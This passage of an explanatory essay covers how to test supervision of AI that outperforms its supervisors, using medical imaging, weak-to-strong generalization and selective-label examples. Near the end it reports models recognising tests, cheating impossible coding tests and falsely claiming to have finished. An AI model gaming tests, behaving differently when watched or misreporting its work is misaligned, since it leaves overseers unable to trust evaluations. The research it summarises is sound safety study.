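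The specialists' grades were not in the training data, so the network had not simply learned their habits. The result shows that a network can get closer to a careful panel's grades when its training data identifies who gave each grade. It can't show whether the network outdid the panel, because the panel was the standard. Weighting the doctors also can't remove an error that all 54 of them share.

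### The cost of noisy labels

Random errors can be averaged away, but this takes more labels. If each label on a yes-or-no question is right with probability *p*, and right labels count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, the expected average is 2*p* − 1. The chance variation in the average of *n* labels shrinks as 1/√*n*, so keeping it the same fraction of 2*p* − 1 requires *n* to grow in proportion to 1/(2*p* − 1)².

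Guan and colleagues use another measure, the mutual information between label and truth, which is how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the right answer. By this measure, 60,000 labels for their digits, of which only 20% were right, should be as useful as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave the same error as the 60,000 noisy ones. The last column applies their measure to a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common.

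| Share of labels that are right | Labels needed per correct label, 1/(2*p* − 1)² | Labels needed, by mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 65.9% | 10 | 13 |
| 51.6% | about 1,000 | about 1,400 |

The last two rows use the scores of the Vancouver ophthalmologists who picked the man's eye from a pair, after and before their lesson. The figure for untrained doctors is very imprecise. Twenty-six doctors judged 100 pairs each and scored 51.6%, but even if all 2,600 answers were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 53.6%. At 53.6%, they would need about 200 times as many labels. At 50%, no number of labels would be enough, because the answers would contain no information.

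Labelling one photograph at a time is harder than choosing between two. If doctors' impressions follow the bell curves assumed earlier, doctors who choose correctly in 65.9% of pairs would label about 61% of single photographs correctly. At that accuracy, replacing one label from patients' records would take about 19 labels from doctors, rather than 10. Trained ophthalmologists would have to label about 34 million photographs to replace the 1.8 million that Google labelled from those records.

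Even that assumes the doctors' errors are random, and many would not be. The doctors had learned five signs, including a larger optic disc and more vessel branches in men. Most of them would judge a man with a small disc and few branches to be female, and a network trained on their labels would learn to do the same. With millions of labels, it would apply the signs more consistently than any doctor, but the five signs would still limit it to getting roughly 65% of pairs right, far fewer than the network Google trained on recorded sex gets right.

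## Testing supervision by hiding a known answer

The estimate that a network trained on ophthalmologists' labels would get roughly 65% of pairs right assumes that the network learns only the signs the doctors used. Researchers could test this assumption because each patient's sex is on record. They would train a network on the doctors' answers with the records hidden, then use the records to score it.

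AI safety researchers use this method to study how well people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But if a future system wrote a million lines of complicated code, no rater could reliably say whether the code was safe to run. Nobody can measure how well human supervision works on such a task, because it has no answer key. So researchers choose a task with known answers, hide them during training, and supervise the model with something weaker than itself. They then compare the model's answers with the hidden ones to see how far it surpassed its supervisor.

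### Small models that supervise large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on the correct answers to half of the examples, then have it answer the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, become the labels.
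2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best that the student could have done with perfect supervision.

All the models had already learned from a huge amount of text before step 1. The supervisor therefore only has to show the student which of its existing skills to use, and labels with mistakes might be enough for that.

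The team summarises each experiment with one number, the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (80 − 70)/(90 − 70), or half, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers scores 1.

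| Task | What the model must do | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Answer yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, the mood of a text and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
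| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students did better than their supervisors almost everywhere. But in chess, stronger students recovered less of the gap with the same supervisor, and some students of very weak supervisors played worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

The weakest result, on reward modelling, matters most for supervision because developers use reward modelling to turn human ratings into a training signal for chatbots. It is also the only one of the three tasks where the "correct" answer is a person's preference, so the experiment can show a student matching the human raters but not surpassing them.

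### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues then tried to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Their most successful method changes the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as either yes (1) or no (0), and α sets how much weight it gets, up to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives an example a 0.3 chance of being a yes, while the student gives it 0.9. The target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's prediction stays high. Ordinary training would have pulled it down towards the supervisor's 0.3. The formula also preserves the student's answer when the student is confidently wrong.

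With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or slightly hurt performance, when the two models were close in size.

Other methods helped on other tasks, but none worked on all three. In chess, the team trained a chain of models, each supervised by a slightly smaller one, and the students improved steadily instead of levelling off. For reward modelling, first training the models on the chatbot conversations without ratings raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

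### Mistakes that a student can copy

On the reward modelling task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training examples, because they had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap there and 15 more on the language tasks, but the researchers needed the hidden answers to find that moment.

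They also tested how much the kind of mistake matters. When they added random errors to the labels, the student became much more accurate than its labels, for the same reason that a network can learn handwritten digits from mostly wrong labels. When they used a supervisor whose reasoning the student could reproduce exactly, the student hardly improved on it.

In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence that gave away the supervisor's answer, so copying took no effort. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the method that lets the student disagree, it fell from about 80% to under 5%.

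A network trained on doctors' labels could easily learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes, because the signs they use, such as the size of the optic disc, are plainly visible in the photograph.

One result offers some hope. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues are cautious about this, and it bears on the first of the ways in which they say their set-up differs from the real problem:

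- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. They may therefore copy human mistakes more easily than a large language model copies those of a small one, and people's mistakes may also be of a different kind.
- The models had probably read text much like the test questions, with human answers. A skill that no person has would not appear in the training text in this way and might be harder to draw out.

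The team also lists assumptions that any plan built on the method would need. For example, the strong model must not be deceiving its supervisors from the start, and the first models to surpass people must do so only moderately. They did not test whether a student would stay accurate once developers used it to train another model, which would learn to exploit the student's errors.

The answers were not perfectly hidden either, because the researchers scored students against them many times while developing their methods. To guard against fitting the methods to those answers, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside until late in the project.

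### A test on photographs

To deal with the second difference, the team ran a smaller test on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The students were networks trained on pictures without category names. The researchers froze these networks and trained only a simple final layer on AlexNet's labels.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
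|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger network | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So the effect doesn't depend on having read the answers somewhere. The table also shows a weakness of the measure. The larger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher. Comparing two students therefore requires their accuracies as well as the share.

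### People who supervise with a model's help

In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor labels the examples once and does nothing more. A person could instead question the model and check its answers against one another before deciding what to believe. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed testing this with human participants and existing models. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It had been trained on far more text about illness than the average person on Reddit had read, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

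Cotra was concerned with tasks that have no objective measure of success. She excluded the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which plays better than any person, because it can learn how well it played from the result of each game. Medical advice provides no such signal, and the people giving feedback may know less than the model.

Her proposal became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, without any help from experts. The experts only judge, at the end, how well the non-experts did. Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should enter the training, since otherwise a team could train the model on expert advice and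 would learn nothing about supervision.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from exams in specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to look through. They could chat with a language model while they worked but could not retrain it. The researchers scored the participants against existing answer keys instead of involving experts, much as a medical study could use the hard label.

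| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but worse than experts. The participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation and looked for contradictions.

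The experiment was small, with four people and 100 questions for each row that involves people. The researchers hired five people for each task but dropped one from each group, because those two scored 84% and 89% without help and so were too skilled to count as non-experts.

Participants also saw the right answer after every question. This hardly improved their scores, but it removed the main difficulty of real supervision, which is that nobody tells a supervisor whether her method is working. Without an answer key, the participants would have been overconfident. When their pooled confidence on an exam question reached the maximum of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

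By contrast, the cardiologists who read ECGs with EchoNext's output found fewer of the structural heart problems than the network did alone. One reason may be that people can ask a chatbot for its reasons and spot contradictions, which cardiologists can't do with an ECG network. The chatbot also made more mistakes, which gave its users more to correct.

### Training on easy cases

Another approach has people label only the easy cases, where they are reliable. The model trains on those cases, and researchers test it on hard cases whose answers they have held back.

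Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, ran this kind of test on school and college questions. They scored a language model on hard questions after training it on easy ones, after training it on hard ones, and with no training. Often the "training" was just about ten worked examples in the prompt. Training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement over no training that hard examples gave.

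The benefit shrank when the training questions were very easy. On college science questions, the share was 74% after training on eighth-grade examples (age 13 or 14) and 57% after third-grade examples (age 8 or 9).

This measure starts from the untrained strong model's score, while the OpenAI measure starts from the weak supervisor's, and the two can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%. If the strong model already scored 78% before training, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but only (80 − 78)/(90 − 78), or one sixth, of the gap between its own starting point and the ceiling. Most of its lead over the supervisor, 8 of the 10 points, existed before the supervisor trained it.

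Hard questions also tend to have worse labels. Hase and colleagues simulated this by making twice as many labels wrong for hard questions as for easy ones. On one set of questions, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after training on easy questions than after training on hard ones.

People can reliably answer even the hardest questions in the test, since otherwise the researchers could not have scored the model. They say the results may not carry over to unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test questions.

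In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used people's labels on easy competition mathematics problems to train a model to tell good solutions from bad ones. That model then scored attempts at hard problems, and they trained a second model on those scores. The second model solved 34.0% of a mixed test set, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of its kind, which had been trained on problems of every difficulty.

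Accuracy rose mainly on easy problems, from 44.1% to 53.8%, compared with a model that had only imitated worked solutions to easy problems. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems solved. The judge was more useful for choosing among many attempts at the same problem, where its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

Results were worse in chess, where Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than with no training.

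### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work uses mathematics to determine when a student can be expected to beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors. One main obstacle is the supervisor, which has to be fairly accurate and whose stated confidence has to match how often it is right. The other is the instruction to imitate it, since too much training on its labels makes the student worse, as the OpenAI team had seen. Even after a lesson, ophthalmologists are hardly accurate enough at judging sex from the retina to be good supervisors for that task.

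*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is more encouraging about poor supervisors. It studies a simplified artificial task in which the supervisor does no better than chance on one kind of hard case, while a slightly more complex student network could in principle answer every case correctly. But this supervisor is at chance only on those hard cases, whereas the untrained ophthalmologists were at chance on all cases.

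The clearest negative result comes from *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025). It analyses three strategies, including the one the OpenAI team used, in which a pretrained model trains briefly on a weak supervisor's labels. None of them meets the paper's criteria for success. The pretrained model and the supervisor's labels are biased in different ways, and combining them does not in general lead to the right answer, however much data there is. The paper proposes a better procedure but describes it as impractical. The conclusion depends on the paper's mathematical framework, and the OpenAI students did improve on their supervisors in practice, but it gives a reason not to expect them to reach the ceiling.

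*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) again uses AlexNet to supervise a much stronger image network, and tests what happens when the images differ from those the supervisor learned from. It also compares a single supervisor with groups of three or more, like comparing one doctor with a panel. One of its image collections, CAMELYON17, consists of medical images of tissue slides. Pathologists read such slides routinely, so the task is closer to ordinary diagnosis than to telling a patient's sex from the retina.

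Research continued in May 2026, when *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) appeared. Both titles suggest that the student's earlier learning accounts for much of the effect. The second paper cites another on whether the effect survives spurious correlations, which in medical images would be shortcuts such as the type of scanner.

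### The same test on retinal photographs

A collection of fundus photographs with each patient's recorded sex has what this design requires except the doctors' labels. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Divide the patients into three groups, so that no patient's photographs appear in more than one.
2. Teach ophthalmologists with the first group, showing them the recorded sex after each answer. This corresponds to training the small model on correct answers.
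3. Have the doctors label the second group one photograph at a time, without the records. Keep a note of who gave each label and how sure they were.
4. Train a network on the doctors' labels, starting from one that has already learned from unlabelled retinal photographs, as RETFound has. Make every decision, including when to stop, without looking at the records.
5. Train an identical network on the recorded sex of the same patients, to find the ceiling.
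6. Uncover the records of the third group and score the doctors and both networks on it.

The first number in this table is the Vancouver doctors' score after their lesson. The others are invented to show how to read the result.

| Reader | AUC for sex |
|---|---|
| Average doctor | 0.66 |
| Several doctors' answers combined | 0.72 |
| Network trained on the doctors' labels | 0.74 |
| Network trained on recorded sex | 0.90 |

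The network has recovered a third of the gap when measured from the average doctor (0.08 of a possible 0.24), but only a ninth when measured from the doctors' combined answers (0.02 of a possible 0.18). Most of its apparent advantage came from averaging out the doctors' random mistakes, which a vote would also have done, so the researchers would have to report both figures.

A student might also score poorly because it had too few labels. If 50 doctors labelled 1,000 photographs each, their 50,000 labels would be only as informative as about 2,600 recorded ones, even if all their mistakes were random. Berk and colleagues reached an AUC of at most 0.72 with about that many recorded labels. Researchers running the experiment would therefore need to repeat the training with different numbers of labels.

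Researchers could also keep only the photographs that the doctors felt surest about, which is a version of training on easy cases. When the OpenAI team kept only the labels the small model was most confident in, this helped if the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at about 70% to 80%. The trained ophthalmologists would probably label about 61% of single photographs correctly, so it might help here too.

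### The same test on electrocardiograms

For ECGs, the hidden answer would be the EF measured by ultrasound. Cardiologists could supply the labels after learning the five measurements that Hughes and colleagues identified, or the formula built from those measurements could supply them without doctors. At Stanford, the formula had an AUC of 0.86, and the network trained on measured EFs had an AUC of 0.94. A network trained on the formula's labels would recover half of the gap if it reached 0.90.

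There is good reason to expect less, because the formula calculates its answer from the same ECG that the network reads. The network could therefore learn to reproduce the formula almost exactly, including its mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, students gained very little from a supervisor they could reproduce. Cardiologists' labels would be less consistent, which might help by making them harder to reproduce.

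The method that lets a student disagree with its supervisor would also need adjusting. On the language tasks, the researchers set the threshold for a firm yes so that half of the examples counted as yes, which suited questions with equal numbers of both answers. Only 7.8% of the Mayo Clinic's patients had a low EF. For unbalanced data like this, the OpenAI team advises estimating the share of yes answers from the supervisor's labels. But if cardiologists miss most patients with a low EF, that estimate will be too low, and the student will learn to miss them as well.

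It is unclear whether anyone has run the complete design on fundus photographs or ECGs, though several teams have done parts of it. Delavari and colleagues taught doctors to judge sex and scored them against the records, but did not train a network on the doctors' answers. Guan and colleagues trained a network on doctors' grades, but their answer key also came from experts. Pierson and colleagues trained one network on patients' reported pain and another on radiologists' grades of the same knees, but used the second only to check their method.

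The EchoNext comparison came close to sandwiching, since the cardiologists did not see the ultrasound results until the end. But EchoNext had been trained on ultrasound results, so the cardiologists were checking a model that had already learned from correct answers.

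## Whether such tests carry over to tasks with only expert judgement

Suppose a team runs the experiment on fundus photographs, and the network trained on ophthalmologists' labels judges sex much better than the ophthalmologists do. The patient's sex is already in the chart, so the result would matter mainly for what it suggests about other tasks, such as grading diabetic eye disease. Guan and colleagues trained a network on doctors' grades of that disease and could score it only against other doctors' grades. Would success at judging sex be a good reason to trust the same training method for grading the disease?

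The existing networks that read from images what experts cannot were trained without expert supervision. The Google network learned from recorded sex, and the Mayo Clinic's network learned from ejection fractions measured by ultrasound. Their success shows that the image contains the signal and that a network can learn it from correct labels. It is no evidence about how well expert supervision works, or whether a network trained that way could surpass the experts.

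These networks show that medical images can contain information that experts do not recover. The best possible AUC for identifying sex is at least 0.97, but nobody knows whether diabetic grading can be more accurate than a careful panel.

### The argument from a known answer to an unknown one

With the experiment done, the argument would run as follows:

1. On a task whose answers the researchers had hidden, the supervision method produced a model that was closer to the truth than its supervisors.
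2. The expert-only task is like the test task in whatever made the method succeed.
3. The model behaves in the same way on both tasks.
4. So the method will probably also bring the model closer to the truth on the expert-only task.

An experiment can establish the first claim. The claims that the tasks are similar and that the model behaves similarly on them concern the task with only expert judgement, where researchers have no known answers to score the model against.

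Bowkis and Buhl, of the UK's AI Security Institute, and colleagues (2026) examine a similar argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. It concerns plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of that research consists of judgements on which people are systematically unreliable, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. One proposal is to train the AI on a similar task that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new one. The researchers object that nobody can directly measure whether the skill has carried over without a way to score the harder task.

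For a more optimistic view, Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks to improve models on other tasks too. Models already write well, although writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing reliably, so developers could give models good feedback on it. On this view, models' success at writing is no guide to how they will do on tasks that experts cannot supervise well.

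### Why tasks with recorded answers are a special group

Researchers can hide an answer only if someone has recorded it, so the tasks available for such tests are not a random sample of all tasks. They tend to have one right answer that an instrument or a clerk could record, and that answer tends to become known soon. Tasks such as grading how far a disease has advanced or judging whether a research finding is sound usually have none of these features.

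Having no way to check their answers can also make experts worse. Professional chick sexers learned from colleagues who could cut a bird open to check its sex if necessary. Doctors who grade photographs rarely find out whether they were right, so a mistake they all learned from the same textbook can survive for decades. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A field with fewer decisive experiments would have taken longer to correct such a mistake.

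The handwritten digits and the OpenAI experiments both showed that supervision by experts works much better when their errors are random than when they share them. Measuring how often the experts agree can mislead a team about which kind of error it faces, because shared errors can raise agreement. In the earlier example of two groups of experts who are each right 80% of the time, one group makes independent errors, while in the other half of each expert's errors fall on the same tenth of the images. The second group would agree more often but provide worse supervision.

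| | All errors independent | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert | 80% | 80% |
| How often two experts agree | 68% | 82% |
| Accuracy of a very large panel's majority | nearly 100% | 90% |

Consider two groups of experts who each answer a yes-or-no question about an image correctly 80% of the time. In the first group, errors are independent, so two experts agree on 68% of images (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). In the second group, everyone is wrong on the same tenth of images, and each expert is independently wrong on one in nine of the rest. Two of these experts agree on about 82% of images, although their labels are worse for training. Without hard labels to check against, a team would probably prefer the second group because its experts agree more often.

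Experts may also be labelling kinds of case they have never seen, which makes them even weaker supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* simulates this with several weak image networks supervising one stronger network. The stronger network usually learned to give the most weight to its best supervisor, without being told which one that was. This helps when one supervisor is better than the others, but it doesn't correct an error that all of them make.

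### When experts partly define the right answer

For some tasks, "beyond expert" has no clear meaning because expert judgement is part of the definition of the right answer. For example, doctors define one type of heart attack, the ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), by a pattern on the ECG. A network might measure the pattern more consistently than a tired doctor, but it cannot find a STEMI in an ECG that lacks the pattern, because that case would not be a STEMI by definition.

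A newer category, occlusion myocardial infarction, covers heart attacks in which an artery is blocked. Doctors can confirm the blockage with an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries taken after injecting dye through a thin tube. A network could find blocked arteries that cardiologists miss on the ECG, and the angiogram would show that it was right. The older category overlaps with this one a great deal, but a network judged by it could not surpass the people who read ECGs.

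A website's rule against harassment is a non-medical example. Whether a message contains a threat is mostly a question of fact. Whether it breaks the rule depends on what the people who apply the rule count as harassment, and no instrument could show that all of them are wrong. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns developers not to treat these two questions as the same. A system that predicts facts well is not necessarily a suitable aid to judgement, though many assume it is. For instance, courts deciding on bail use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, but these predictions do not settle whether the defendant ought to be released.

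A model can still apply the harassment rule better than one moderator. If the right answer is what a group of moderators would decide after a long discussion, a model that predicts that decision better than a single hurried moderator has surpassed her, but it could not surpass the group's decision. A supervision method that surpassed experts at judging sex from the retina would have been recovering a fact that doesn't depend on their judgement, the patient's sex, whereas the harassment rule has no such fact to recover.

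Grades of diabetic retinopathy depend only partly on expert judgement. The damage to the blood vessels is a fact about the eye, but committees chose where one grade ends and the next begins. A network might detect damage that doctors overlook, but it can't show that the boundary between two grades is wrong. It could show at most that a different boundary predicts blindness better.

### Hard labels that exist only for some patients

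Many conditions have a definitive test, but doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail, where we learn whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him before trial. The label is selective because an earlier human decision determines who gets one. Labels from echocardiograms and biopsies are selective for the same reason.

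In the following invented example, 1,000 patients have an ECG, and doctors send 200 of them for an echocardiogram. The last column would be unknown in real life.

| | Scanned | Not scanned | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a weak heart | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak hearts that the network flags | 27 | 8 | 35 |
| Healthy patients that the network flags | 51 | 78 | 129 |
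| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% | 86% |

Researchers who work from the hospital's echocardiograms see only the patients who were scanned. They would report a sensitivity of 90%, although the network finds only 70% of all weak hearts, because advanced disease is both easier for the network to detect and more likely to make a doctor order a scan. They would also report too low a specificity, because the healthy people whom doctors send for a scan tend to look ill.

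The comparison with doctors is even more distorted. The doctors missed 20 of the 50 weak hearts, but the hospital's data contain none of these misses, because a weak heart enters the data only when a doctor orders a scan. The network found 8 of those 20 but gets no credit for them. Similarly, when a panel's own answers are the standard, no system can score higher than the panel, although here every label comes from an ultrasound machine. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

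In prostate cancer, the missing cases can be numerous. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men with a high blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate. In one large trial, researchers also took biopsies from men with low levels. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that 17% of the men with a PSA below 3 nanograms per millilitre had cancer. A study that leaves such men out, or counts them as healthy, overstates the share of cancers that the blood test finds.

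A common statistical correction for this uses the few men who had a biopsy despite a low PSA to estimate how many of the others have cancer. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, such corrections fail when the number of missed cancers in the data is small. Suppose doctors biopsy 20 of 900 men with a low PSA. If they find one cancer, the estimate for the whole group is 45, and if they find two, it is 90.

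The correction also assumes that the 20 men are like the other 880, apart from recorded differences that researchers can adjust for. But a doctor who orders a biopsy despite a low PSA usually has a reason, and it may not be in the records. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values for a model's performance instead of a single figure. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some patients seem so clearly healthy that no doctor ever tests them, which leaves researchers with no similar tested patients to stand in for them, however they weight the data.

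Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the missing labels with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 80%. The researchers start with the defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and remove those the model rates as most likely to abscond until 80% of that judge's original caseload remains. They then compare the share of this group who failed to return to court with the share among defendants the stricter judge released. If the model's group has the lower share, the model chose better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The comparison requires the two judges to have had similar defendants, and it gives no information about the 10% whom the lenient judge detained.

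Hospitals could do something similar with doctors who order scans at different rates. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, derive the conditions under which such differences determine a model's error rate exactly, and limits on the error rate when those conditions are not met.

### A network that can learn the ranking backwards

Selective labels can make a network look better than it is. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) argue in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that such labels can even teach it to rank patients in the wrong order. This can happen if a diagnosis includes cases that the image does not show.

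Suppose 10% of patients have a heart condition that leaves no trace on the ECG, so that it is equally common among people with normal and abnormal ECGs. Doctors test 90% of everyone with an abnormal ECG. Among people with a normal ECG, they test 90% of those with the condition, because these patients have severe chest pain, and 5% of the others. For people with normal ECGs, testing multiplies the odds of having the condition:

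odds among the tested = odds among everyone × (chance of a test with the condition / chance of a test without it)

This gives 1/9 × 0.90/0.05 = 2, or two patients with the condition for each one without it.

| Share of patients who have the condition | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Tested patients | 67% | 10% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 10% |

A network trained only on tested patients will treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger, but among untested patients, for whom a hospital might want to use it, a normal ECG is a sign of lower risk.

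Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They further trained three ECG networks on patients who had had an angiogram, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. The networks reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients. After another 65,854 emergency visits, the patient had neither an angiogram nor a stress test, so there was no label for blocked arteries. The researchers instead checked who had a major heart event or died within 30 days. The networks' AUCs for this outcome were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

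The researchers then trained networks on 14,367 ECGs from patients in Chongqing who had all had angiograms. They used a different diagnosis as the label each time and tested the networks in Boston.

| Diagnosis used as the label | AUC for a stent or bypass, patients with an angiogram | AUC for a major event within 30 days, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion myocardial infarction | 0.64 | 0.71 |
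| STEMI | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Unstable angina (reduced blood flow without lasting damage, often with a normal ECG) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Any of the acute coronary diagnoses | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The broad label had the highest AUC among patients with angiograms but was almost useless among patients without them. Among these untested patients, 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores for unstable angina had a major event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth with the lowest scores.

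The results fit the explanation, but other causes could contribute. A major event is a different outcome from a stent, and some of the untested patients may have been too frail for an angiogram or died of something else. The network for unstable angina may also have learned partly to recognise the absence of a heart attack, since some of the Chongqing patients without unstable angina were having one. High scores would then go to patients at lower risk even without selective testing. In the researchers' simulations, where they knew the truth, the ranking reversed only when testing was selective and many cases were undetectable.

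This could also mislead a team that tests supervision by hiding an answer. If the team hid angiogram results, it could score its networks only on patients who had had an angiogram. A method that came close to the ceiling on those patients would seem successful, but its network might still rank the other patients worse than chance. The test has to resemble the intended use in its patients as well as its task.

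### Whether the model behaves the same

It is fairly safe to assume that an image network behaves the same way in both settings. A trained network with fixed numbers calculates the same output from a photograph whether or not the patient's record exists. Its performance can change with the camera or the patients, but it cannot respond to being scored.

Language models can respond to being tested if something in the text reveals it. Developers have reported models remarking in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a clue can get in by accident. An AI agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, might save it under a file name containing the word "scheming", which the model under test could read. A human researcher would be less likely to make that mistake, but models can also pick up subtler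 clues that a reviewer would not think to look for.

During training, developers can reward correct answers on tasks with an answer key, but on other tasks they reward answers that people approve of. A model could learn to be accurate on the first kind and persuasive on the second without any intent to deceive, by responding to what earned the reward in each. A test with a hidden answer tends to resemble the first kind, so it would measure the accurate behaviour.

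Behaviour can also change when a task becomes too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on coding tasks designed to be impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. But the tasks for which people most want to use such models may be ones that nobody has solved, unlike most test tasks.

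Researchers can check for this problem by asking a model to tell test tasks from real ones. If its AUC is well above 0.5, it can tell them apart, and the test results deserve less trust. An AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that it can't, since a better prompt might draw out the ability.

### What partial checks can support

Even when a task relies on expert judgement, some of the answers can often be checked against the world. The most direct way is to obtain hard labels for a random subset of cases, chosen without regard to what doctors suspect. The trial behind the PSA figures came close to this, because after seven years its researchers recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis. *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen* reports that 5,587 of 8,575 men in the placebo group (65.2%) had at least one biopsy, and 21.9% of those biopsied had cancer. The third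 who had no biopsy may have differed from the rest, but the result is much more informative than records of men whom doctors already suspected of having cancer.

Such a sample supports a claim about the whole group it came from, including people whom doctors would never have tested. It is expensive when the condition is rare. In the invented hospital, scanning a random 200 of the 800 unscanned patients would find only about five people with weak hearts, too few to measure sensitivity well. The test can also be imperfect. In an autopsy study, 12-sample prostate biopsies found 36% to 53% of all cancers and about 80% of the clinically significant ones. Some tasks have no definitive test to apply to a random subset.

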